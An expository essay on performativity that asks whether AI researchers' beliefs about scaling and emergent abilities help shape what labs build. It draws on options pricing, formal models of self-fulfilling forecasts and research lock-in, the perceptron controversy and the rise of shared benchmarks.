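# How researchers' beliefs about AI capabilities shape what labs build and test

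## What it means for a belief about AI to make itself true

A theory or prediction is performative when its use changes the thing it describes. Sociologists developed the idea by studying economics, where traders and regulators act on economists' models and markets shift in response. The same effect could plausibly occur in AI research, because many of the people with strong theories about where AI abilities come from also decide which AI systems to build. A lab whose leaders expect larger models to be more capable buys the computers to build them. When those models turn out well, the leaders have new evidence for their belief, but no one learns what other systems the same money could have produced.

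### Making and testing a large model

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that computes a likely next piece of text from the text before it. Engineers train one in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous, varied body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, called the loss. Mid-training continues this process on a smaller set of higher-quality data. In post-training, engineers shape the model's behaviour by training it on examples of good answers or by using reinforcement learning (RL), in which a scoring procedure grades the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. At every stage, someone has to choose the data, the amount of computation and the tasks worth rewarding.

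Researchers measure the result in two main ways. They compute the loss on text held back from training, and they run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. The loss is a technical number that changes smoothly and is of little interest outside the field, and labs announce benchmark scores instead.

Researchers disagree about where the abilities of these models come from. The scaling hypothesis is the belief that applying known methods with more computing power and data will yield most or all further capabilities. It rests on scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its size, training data and computing power. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) gives the usual form as a power law, loss = a × Cᵏ, where C is the computation spent and k is negative. The exponents it cites run from −0.07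 to −0.35 across vision, language and audio tasks. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 15 percent at −0.07 and about 55 percent at −0.35. These curves alone don't establish the hypothesis, because a lower loss only means better prediction of unseen text. Supporters add an argument about compression, which holds that a model must capture something of the world that produced a text to predict it really well.

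An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Researchers often describe these abilities as appearing suddenly, at sizes nobody predicted. If that is right, a lab cannot know what a bigger model will do until it has trained one, which is a reason both to train it and to worry about it.

Another belief is that models can learn to reason. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers, and developers use RL to strengthen the chains that lead to correct results. Researchers agree that these models solve very hard problems but disagree about whether RL creates a general skill or mostly draws out what the model learned in pretraining. A lab's view on this affects how it divides its money between pretraining and RL.

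### From the bank run to Barnesian performativity

The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 with a story about a bank. Depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton reserved the term for beliefs that start out false, according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), and his main application was racial discrimination. That restriction now looks too narrow. The sociologist Healy takes up Daya Krishna's 1971 objection that a bank that stays open also does so because its depositors believe in it. A belief can sustain itself whether it began as true or false, so showing that a belief is performative does not show that it is mistaken.

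Fifty years after Merton, the French sociologist Michel Callon made the much broader claim that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions." This use of "performs" goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who called utterances "performative" if they do something instead of reporting something, such as "I apologise" or "I bet you sixpence". Callon's claim covers nearly everything from accountancy to central banking, so it is hard to see what would count against it.

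*An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie 2006) divides performativity into claims of different strength. Generic performativity means only that people outside the university use some piece of economics. Effective performativity means that this use changes what people do or what results, in any direction. In Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using a theory makes the world more like the theory's description of it. In counterperformativity, using the theory makes the world less like that description.

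Generic performativity is easy to establish, because an observer can watch people use the theory. Any stronger claim requires a comparison with what would have happened without the theory. MacKenzie mentions the American auctions of radio spectrum, which economists celebrated as a triumph of game theory. Two critics, Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah, in effect suggested that the auctions would have come out much the same without it. If they were right, people used the theory but it had little or no effect on the outcome.

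The handbook chapter lists "Barnesian performativity" among later names for Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, and MacKenzie grants that it could be read that way. One of his reasons for using a new word is that a prophecy sounds like something in people's heads, whereas a theory can also be built into software, routines and equipment, where it affects even users who doubt it or have never heard of it. An industry can write a forecast into its schedules, as chip makers did with Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. Similarly, an engineer can follow a training plan computed from a scaling law without believing anything in particular about intelligence.

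### The option formula, before and after 1987

MacKenzie's main case is the formula for pricing options that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price, called the strike, on or before a set date. In the same year, Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, published a more rigorous derivation of the formula, and the Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options market, opened.

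The reasoning goes like this. Suppose a trader sells a call option and holds just enough of the share to cancel the risk, adjusting the holding from moment to moment. The combined position is riskless, so it must earn exactly what a riskless loan earns; if it earned more, anyone could borrow money, set up the position and pocket a certain profit. That condition fixes the option's price. For a share now at x that pays no dividend, a strike c, a riskless interest rate r, a time T to the final date and a volatility σ (a measure of how much the share price fluctuates), the basic call is worth

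x·N(d₁) − c·e^(−rT)·N(d₂), where d₁ = [ln(x/c) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

and N is the cumulative normal distribution. Only σ is not directly observable. Traders can therefore run the formula backwards: they put in an option's market price and read off the volatility it implies. If the formula is right, all options on one share with one final date should imply the same volatility, whatever their strikes. On a graph of implied volatility against strike, the result should be a flat line.

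At first, option prices fit the Black-Scholes model poorly. MacKenzie's *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003) recounts that Black and Scholes found only a rough match in a broker's records from New York's small, informal market, and that Scholes's student Dan Galai found larger gaps in the early Chicago prices. By the second half of the 1970s, the Chicago gaps had become economically insignificant.

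Part of the explanation is a trade called spreading. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which traders used on the exchange floor to find pairs of options on the same share where one was expensive relative to the other. They sold the expensive option and bought the cheap one. Selling lowered the first price and buying raised the second, which flattened the line. The most thorough early tests of the formula, which the economist Mark Rubinstein ran on Chicago trades from 1976 to 1978, checked whether the line was flat, so traders had been removing the deviations he was looking for. Healy, who is sceptical of much else in the book, considers this match between the trade and the test its strongest evidence.

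The formula's assumptions also became more accurate. It assumes that trading costs nothing and that people can borrow freely at the riskless rate, which was far from true in 1973. A Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, forbade buying shares entirely on credit. Regulators later let options dealers finance their protective shareholdings entirely with borrowed money, provided the holdings stayed close to the quantity calculated with the formula. MacKenzie calls this a "delightfully direct loop", in which regulators used the model to make one of its own assumptions true.

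The measured fit also depended on judgement. Rubinstein found identical options trading at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the price of the underlying share apparently didn't change, so he used weighted averages. He also excluded the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day because he considered prices at those times artificial. He had traded options himself and the decision was sensible, but it removed some of the most frantic trading from the test.

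Traders' belief in a pricing formula could help make it true only within limits set by their profits and losses. MacKenzie imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published prices twice as high, and that everyone had adopted them. Buyers would have lost money systematically, other traders would have exploited the error, and the formula would not have lasted.

On 19 October 1987 the American stock market crashed, and futures on the S&P 500 share index fell 29 percent in a day. The formula assumes that price changes follow a log-normal pattern, in which extreme moves are very rare. A later calculation based on that assumption put the probability of such a fall at about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. After the crash the flat line became a slope, which traders call the volatility skew, and it has persisted. MacKenzie considers whether use of the theory had made the market fit it less well, which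 would be counterperformativity. Portfolio insurance, a technique derived from option theory, led investors to sell as prices fell, which may have deepened the crash. He concludes that nobody can determine how large a part the technique played.

### Objections to the idea

In *Performativity*, the philosopher Mäki (2013) objects that sociologists have blurred a useful term, "performative". Saying "I promise" constitutes a promise rather than causing one. No economic model relates to a market in that way. People learn the model, come to trust it and change their behaviour, which changes prices, and each of these steps is causal. Calling the whole process performative hides the difference between constituting a thing and causing it.

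Mäki is right about Austin, but conceding this changes little in MacKenzie's account. MacKenzie's stronger categories already depend on what a market would have been like without the theory, which is a causal question. If a market fits a theory better after the theory is adopted, he treats that as consistent with Barnesian performativity but not as proof of it. Mäki's objection does mean that a lab's talk of scaling isn't enough to show that such talk produced its models. Showing that requires tracing the path from the belief to a decision and from the decision to a result.

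Another objection disputes the facts of the case. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued in *Constructing a market, performing theory* that option theory succeeded because traders used it and markets moved towards its assumptions, not because it had discovered existing price patterns. Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, replies that the model never became self-fulfilling, and takes the 1987 crash as proof that the financial world never fitted the underlying theory. This seems correct for the log-normal assumption, which MacKenzie himself says did not become truer, although other assumptions did. But option prices in the late 1970s did fit the model, on the tests of the time. The two writers disagree partly because MacKenzie is discussing the prices and Brisset the theory of share movements behind them. The same ambiguity would confuse a discussion of AI. "Scaling works" might refer to a loss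 curve, a list of new abilities or an explanation of why those abilities appear, and a lab's decisions could affect one of these without affecting the others.

Another worry is that the vocabulary has a label for every outcome, since sociologists use one word for theories that become truer through use and another, "counterperformative," for theories that become less true. This is a fair complaint about loose usage, but the definitions are stricter. A theory that turns out wrong is counterperformative only if its use caused the misfit. If people use the theory and nothing changes, as critics allege happened in the spectrum auctions, that refutes both claims. The thesis can therefore be proved wrong, as long as whoever advances it names the direction and mechanism of the effect before looking at the result. MacKenzie showed the restraint this requires when he declined to settle the question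 of portfolio insurance.

### What carries over to AI

Banks, money and options exchanges exist because people treat them as existing. Healy contrasts them with Halley's Comet, which would exist without us. AI models are somewhere in between, and their exact position matters.

Once engineers have fixed the data, the code and the computer, the training run is on the comet's side. The loss falls or it does not. People can agree to treat a metal disk as money and thereby make it money, but no convention makes a failed training run succeed. Everything before the run is different, since a model is a made thing and somebody's expectations decided what to make. van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, notes that theories can change their objects directly, when people hear of them and react, or indirectly, through institutions and policy, and that the indirect route is open to sciences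 other than the social ones. He adds that the strength of the effect depends on how far a claim travels, how many people accept it and how relevant it is to them. A forecast about scaling from an unknown blogger and the same forecast from the head of a lab with a large computing budget are the same claim with very different power. (Computer scientists study a related feedback mathematically, under the name of performative prediction.)

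Mäki tries to make the sociologists' usage look absurd by asking whether they would say that physics "performs" bridges and computers. His example is still useful, because it helps separate two kinds of belief. Engineers who build a bridge with the laws of mechanics do not make those laws any truer. But engineers who believed in suspension bridges could make it true that the longest bridges are suspension bridges, within the limits that mechanics sets, because that claim is about which bridges exist. Beliefs about AI come in both kinds. The claim that loss falls with computation as a power law is close to a law of mechanics. The belief that the most capable systems are the largest ones is about what people have built, and it would be true in a world where every well-funded lab had only tried building larger systems.

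Researchers' beliefs could influence even the power law to some degree. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe how engineers use scaling laws to choose a model's size and the amount of data before an expensive run. This is generic performativity, and it is also effective performativity if the engineers would otherwise have chosen differently. If a lab treated every departure from the predicted curve as a fault, repaired the runs that fell short and abandoned those it could not repair, its record would show an excellent fit, for much the same reason that spreading flattened the line in Chicago. Whether any lab has done this enough to matter is an empirical question.

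Convention plays the largest role in measurement. Whether a model solved a given problem is a fact, but whether solving problems of that type counts as "reasoning", or a jump in a score counts as "emergence", depends partly on how researchers agree to use those words. That agreement usually takes the form of a benchmark.

### Four questions and two rival explanations

A belief that helped to make itself true can look, from a distance, just like one that merely accompanied events. Four questions help to tell them apart:

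1. Did people hold the belief before they made the choice?
2. Would a rival belief have led to a different choice?
3. Did the choice produce the evidence that people now cite for the belief?
4. Could that evidence have come out against the belief?

Black and Scholes published their option formula before market prices converged on it, so the belief came before the result. That order is harder to establish for companies, whose leaders may credit a success to a philosophy they formed only afterward. It is less clear that Black and Scholes's economic theory caused the change in prices. The mathematician Edward Thorp had traded on his own hedging calculations before 1973. Like Black and Scholes, he set the share's expected return to the riskless rate, though he called his choice guesswork. He thought markets were inefficient and looked for errors to exploit, while Black and Scholes reasoned from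 the premise that such easy profits should not exist. Opposite beliefs about markets could thus lead to much the same trades, and the formula may have changed prices more than the economic theory around it did.

For the third question, spreading is the link, though MacKenzie presents this as plausible rather than proven. The fourth question has the clearest answer, because the evidence after 1987 did go against the formula. In AI, the answer depends on the belief. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that a scaling law can fail, because the loss could stop falling as computation grows. They argue that the expectation that larger models will bring unpredictable new abilities cannot fail in the same way, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If a lab trains a larger model because of that expectation and finds something new, the finding is real, but it does not test the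 expectation.

Even a belief that passes all four questions may have succeeded mainly because it was right. This is Healy's main reservation about the option case. A wrong formula would have had the same match between trade and test, but its users would have gone broke, so the formula must have spread partly because it was a real discovery about how to trade options in those markets. MacKenzie answers that a formula that was simply correct would not have stopped fitting in 1987. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the formula was correct for all time, but a weaker one to Healy, who thinks it was a discovery about a particular game and that making the discovery changed the game. Healy's view seems the most sensible starting assumption for AI as well, because large training runs are too expensive, and their results depend too little on opinion, for a thoroughly wrong belief about them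 to survive many rounds.

Alternatively, money and competition may have driven both the belief and the choice. As the option formula took hold, American exchanges abolished fixed commissions, credit became easier and computers became much faster. These changes would have pushed markets towards the formula's assumptions even if no trader had used it. Similarly, an AI lab may buy more computing power because its rivals are buying it, and profess the scaling hypothesis because investors pay for scale. Belief and spending would then rise together with neither causing the other. Separating these explanations requires cases where beliefs and incentives diverged, such as a lab that kept to an unfashionable method while money flowed elsewhere, or two labs with similar budgets and different theories that built different things.

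## Formal models of beliefs that steer their own evidence

Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have each built mathematical models in which people act on a belief and their actions change the evidence about it. Such models can leave out money and competition, which obscure the effect of beliefs in a real lab. They show how far a belief could confirm itself without other influences, and under which assumptions.

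### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts undermine themselves. As van Basshuysen summarises the argument, firms read the forecast and change their production, which makes the forecast false. A corrected forecast doesn't help, because firms react to that one too, which could lead to an endless series of false predictions.

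A reply came in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, while the economist Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog. They argued that a forecaster could in principle publish a number that matches the outcome it causes. Say that announcing probability p for an event makes its true probability R(p). The forecast is self-consistent if

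p = R(p).

Suppose the true probability of an event is R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p after a forecaster announces p. The forecast is correct when R(p) = p, which gives p = 0.4. If the forecaster ignores the reaction and announces 0.2, the true probability becomes 0.3. Announcing 0.3 makes it 0.35, and announcing 0.35 makes it 0.375. This is Morgenstern's endless series of false forecasts, but the error halves each time, so the series converges to 0.4.

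A solution exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) prove this with a drawing in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of later research on the problem. The forecast runs along the horizontal side of a square and the outcome along the vertical side, and the diagonal marks where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal.

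If the response R is continuous, at least one forecast is self-consistent, but there may be several, and some discontinuous responses have self-consistent forecasts too. Suppose investors fund a technology only if forecasters give it at least an even chance of working. It works 80 percent of the time with funding and 10 percent without, so R(p), the chance that it works given a forecast of p, is 0.1 when p is below 0.5 and 0.8 otherwise. Both 0.1 and 0.8 are self-consistent. A forecaster who announced 0.8 for a hundred such technologies would see about 80 work, and one who announced 0.1 would see about 10. Both would have excellent records, but no one could tell from either record that the other forecast would also have come true. People who judge AI forecasters by their track records therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a forecast affected the outcome.

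Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that using the 1954 result to find the self-consistent forecast requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the announcement. If the audience in the first example reacted half as strongly, R would be 0.2 + 0.25p and the self-consistent forecast would be about 0.27 instead of 0.4. Even the size of the reaction to election polls is uncertain. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that published studies disagree on the strength of both the bandwagon and the underdog effect. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

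Palacio-Vera's own model divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid an expected traffic jam are hermits. In a group of only trackers, a forecaster can make a correct public prediction even when a correct private one is impossible, provided everyone believes the forecaster. The forecaster's success then depends much more on credibility than on insight into the underlying facts. The investors in the example above behave like trackers if each one backs a technology because the forecast suggests that others will.

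### Models that change their own data

Computer scientists study the same problem in predictive models, where a prediction can help make itself true or false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital may arrange extra care that prevents it.

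Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in the paper *Performative Prediction* that founded this line of research, describe a model by its parameters, θ. They write ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people act on the model's predictions. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

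A model θₛ is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it brings about:

θₛ minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θₛ).

A model θₒ is performatively optimal if no other model would do better after people had reacted to that other model:

θₒ minimises PR(θ) over θ.

The test for stability holds the data still while it compares models. The test for optimality lets the data change with each model.

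Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature x is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the bias the coin would have anyway and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and x = +1, the stable model predicts heads 75 percent of the time. This matches the true probability, which would have been 70 percent without the prediction's influence. The optimal model predicts 83 percent when the truth is about 77 percent, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188. Its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, and an observer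 can't tell from a low error rate alone which of the two produced it.

In practice, engineers deal with shifting data by retraining. They collect new data, fit the best model to them, deploy it and start again. In the coin example, starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable point if

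ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount, γ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best model, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If the data shift too much in response to the model, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0.

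Retraining can converge to a stable point that is the worst available choice. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this with a simple construction in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In a version with easy numbers, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the data always land at z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Here γ and β both equal 1 and ε is 0.75, so retraining converges. Starting from θ = 1, the data are at 0.75 and the loss is −0.25 (lower is better). The best model for those data is θ = 0.75, which would cut the loss to −0.28 if the data stayed put. But the data move to 0.56, and the loss rises to −0.14. The next round would cut the loss to −0.16 on fixed data, but the data move again and it rises to −0.08. The process ends at θ = 0 with a loss of 0, the highest loss any model in the range could have. Every step improved the loss on the current data, and retraining stops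 at θ = 0 because that is already the best model for the data it produces.

This outcome requires fairly strong feedback. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that, when the data respond weakly enough, every stable point lies close to every optimal one. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how steeply the loss changes with the data. In the example above this limit is 1.5, which is more than the distance from the stable point to the edge of the range, so it excludes no point in the range. If ε were 0.05, the limit would be 0.1, and the loss at the stable point would be only slightly higher than at the optimal one.

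Stability is also easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that an engineer can confirm stability by examining one model and the data it produces. Confirming optimality requires comparing that model with how every other possible model would perform on the data that model would produce. A lab that says its experiments support its approach is claiming something like stability. That claim may be true even if a different approach, with the different experiments it would have prompted, would have done better.

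The comparison with a research lab is loose, however. The basic framework has no memory, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. But a lab that returns to an old method brings everything it has learned since. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions with memory, but nobody has measured anything like ε for a research programme, so we can't use the convergence condition to tell whether a real lab is in the harmless range or the harmful one.

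### Losing a better method by not trying it

A lab can also miss a better method if it stops collecting evidence about it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked in 1990 how a scientific community should divide its effort between rival methods. If all scientists judge the evidence the same way, they should all choose whichever method looks best, and the others get no attention. Kitcher argued that rewards can spread scientists across methods, because a scientist who wants credit may do better on a less promising method with fewer competitors. His model assumes that scientists know each method's prospects, which is often what they are trying to find out.

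Later models drop that assumption and treat research as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler can only learn how often a machine pays out by playing it. Someone who always plays the machine that looks best so far may have an unlucky start on the better one, switch to another, and never learn that the first was better. Economists call this incomplete learning.

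Suppose a lab knows that method A succeeds 45 percent of the time. Method B succeeds 60 percent of the time, but the lab doesn't know that. It starts with a Beta(2,2) prior on B's success rate, which is like having already seen two successes and two failures. After n trials of B with s successes, it estimates B's success rate as (2 + s)/(4 + n). The lab always funds the method with the higher estimated success rate.

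| Results with B so far | Estimate for B | Next choice | Chance of this sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | B | 1 |
| failure | 0.40 | A, for good | 0.4 |
| success, failure | 0.50 | B | 0.24 |
| success, failure, failure | 0.43 | A, for good | 0.096 |

The lab therefore abandons B, the better method, with probability 0.4 after one trial, 0.496 by the third and 0.542 by the fifth. The probability eventually levels off at roughly 0.6. Trials of A provide no evidence about B, so the lab never returns to B. The lab updates its beliefs correctly throughout. Its only mistake is to value each trial solely for its chance of success and ignore the value of the information it provides.

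A second lab in the model also puts B at 50 percent but holds that estimate more firmly, with a Beta(20,20) prior. It would drop B after five failures in a row at the earliest, which has a probability of about 0.01. If the labs share their results and the first lab gives up on B after one failure, the second carries on, and a single success lifts the first lab's estimate from 0.4 to 0.5 and brings it back. The chance that both labs abandon B for good is below 0.1. But a firmer prior also makes a lab slower to drop B when B is bad. If B succeeded only 30 percent of the time, the first lab working alone would drop it after about three trials on average, and the second after about 15.

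A second lab helps only if it runs the trials, and it might not. *Be My Guinea Pig* describes an experiment with a two-player version of the problem. A player who chooses the safe option learns nothing from it but can watch what happens to a player who takes the risk. The paper treats this as a free-rider problem. Two labs that each hope to learn from the other's failures may both end up funding A.

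Sharing results can also do harm. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman imagines four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists test it. The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it, which happens 16 percent of the time. Once everyone has seen both results, even the most optimistic researcher is down to 0.46, and all four use the old treatment from then on. If she had seen only her own result, she would have dropped to about 0.56 and run another test.

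Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, researchers sat in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, and in others everyone saw all the results. The rings found the better method more often but took longer. When the better method does poorly by chance in a ring, only a few researchers are discouraged, so someone is usually still testing it when its results improve.

This effect appears in the model but is fragile. Zollman's methods succeeded 50 and 50.1 percent of the time, so they are extremely hard to tell apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeats the simulations with other values. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. Larger groups also reduced the advantage.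 In groups of 100, with Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected network found the better method 99 percent of the time, in an average of 20 rounds, while the ring always found it but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

Limiting communication matters only when learning is difficult, because there are few researchers, small batches of data or methods of similar quality. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues see better remedies than secrecy, such as having researchers keep exploring a method that looks worse, or requiring stronger evidence before they reject one. In all the models they discuss, researchers need some temporary diversity of opinion, which makes this a safer lesson than any advice about who should talk to whom.

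### From a model to an actual lab

Rosenstock and colleagues describe these models as "how-potentially" stories, meaning that they identify something that might happen in a real community and is worth looking for. Together, the models suggest that lock-in is most likely where a method produces evidence only if someone pays to try it, where trials are few and noisy, and where the people who control funding start with similar views. Large AI training runs fit the first condition well and probably the second, since each one is expensive. Determining whether leading labs think alike requires historical evidence.

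No model can show that lock-in has happened. In the worked example, a lab that wrongly abandons B leaves a record of one failed trial followed by steady work on A. If B were the worse method, with a 30 percent success rate, the most likely record would be the same. One failure has a probability of 0.7 if B is bad and 0.4 if B is good, so the record is less than twice as likely if B is bad. Settling whether the lab was wrong to abandon B requires more trials of B.

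## Earlier cases: perceptrons, shared benchmarks and Moore's law

Neural networks are a real example of a method dropped too early, like method B. Most American researchers and funders gave up on them in the 1960s, but a few people kept testing them, and neural networks now underlie almost all of AI.

### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron at Cornell in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. His Mark 1 machine had a "retina" of 400 input points, 512 association units that each received signals from at most 40 of those points, and 8 output units. An output unit multiplied each incoming signal by an adjustable weight, added up the results and fired if the total passed a threshold. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights could do a task, his training rule would find one in a finite number of steps.

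For some tasks, no such setting exists. Suppose a unit with two inputs should fire when exactly one of them is on. Each weight must exceed the threshold by itself, and the threshold can't be negative, because the unit must not fire when both inputs are off. But then the two weights together also exceed the threshold, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. An extra "hidden" unit solves the problem by sending a strong negative signal when both inputs are on. Researchers knew this by 1961, but they had no reliable rule for training a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights.

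*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis that MacKenzie supervised, reconstructs what happened next from papers and interviews. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of networks with one trainable layer. They required each association unit to take input from only a small part of the retina, since a perceptron was supposed to work by combining local evidence. They proved that a perceptron cannot determine whether the number of active points is odd or even unless at least one unit takes input from the whole retina. For a perceptron to determine whether a figure is in one piece, some units must take input from more points as the retina grows, reaching many hundreds on a retina of 100 by 100.

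Those results are theorems, but Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about networks with several trainable layers, and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Many readers treated the theorems and the conjecture as one finding. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that people had read the book as proof that the whole approach was dead, although it "really demonstrated something much less than this". He also admitted to "some hostility" and to believing that neural networks were wasting research money. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this reading of the book to the rise of symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit rules and by then had its own funding and authority.

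It is much less clear that the book caused the decline. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford spent years trying to train several layers, failed, and moved to signal processing in the mid-1960s. A group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to robotics after its neural network funding ran out in 1966. Marvin Denicoff, who had worked at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before 1969. But Minsky said in 1981 that researchers had written several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". Both accounts could be partly right, because Minsky and Papert's arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s. The book probably discouraged researchers from returning to neural networks more than it drove them out.

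Olazaran goes further, arguing that the case against neural networks was not compelling in itself and that the critics won by recruiting stronger allies. His argument is convincing for the conjecture, but less so for the retreat from neural networks as a whole. Widrow had a good technical reason to stop, as he told Olazaran that he "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

Minsky published his doubts in 1961, before most of the retreat. Rosenblatt believed the opposite and worked into his final years on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leaders of symbolic AI, cited "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their approach. Competitors were scarce partly because funders had stopped paying for them, which is the best sign that the prevailing belief helped to produce its own evidence. This is Barnesian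 performativity of a limited kind, since the belief made the field look more as believers described it but did not change what a multilayer network could do.

That is why the belief could be overturned. Small groups kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, and Europe became relatively stronger in this work. In the 1980s David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation, a procedure that adjusts each weight in every layer according to how much it contributed to an error. One of their networks learned the two-input task above in 2,232 training cycles, though Papert was unimpressed by how long it took. Neural networks later lost favour again, and most machine-learning researchers considered deep ones, with many layers, impractical and inelegant. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), few of them foresaw the change that came in 2012, when a deep network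 called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough result on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs.

### Shared benchmarks

AlexNet's result persuaded people quickly because the field had already agreed on how to measure progress. Before the 1980s, it had no such agreement. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave a few leading AI groups large grants with few conditions, which a researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) called "patient money". Researchers demonstrated their systems, and an impressive demonstration counted as progress.

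*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the change to speech recognition. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget and a sceptical agency to persuade, proposed a contest. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had not seen, the team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and everyone would share their methods. DARPA called this the common task framework. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon and a statistical model from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly in 1987 and decisively against a larger field in 1988.

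The practice spread to other problems. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online, and researchers began to rank methods by training them on one part of a dataset and testing them on the rest. The ImageNet contest worked the same way from 2010 to 2017.

Koch and Peterson argue that the use of shared benchmarks created conditions that favoured deep learning. They base this on 45 interviews and the topics of 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. Benchmarks measure how accurately a method predicts, not how well it explains, how simple it is or whether it can learn from few examples. Machine-learning papers once commonly included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so show when a method needs too many. Tables of final scores largely replaced them. Deep networks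 do very well in such tables because they keep improving with more data and computing power. AlexNet was nearly identical in design to a network from 1989, but it had 60 million parameters instead of 10,000, and its makers used graphics chips to train it on over a million labelled images.

For about 25 years, however, benchmarks coexisted with a wide variety of methods, and in the early 2000s neural networks were losing ground to rivals. Benchmarks therefore favoured whichever method gained most from data and computing power, rather than neural networks as such. Neural networks became that method only when both were plentiful. Koch and Peterson write that other methods "effectively faded away after 2013", meaning that the number of papers on them stayed level while the field grew.

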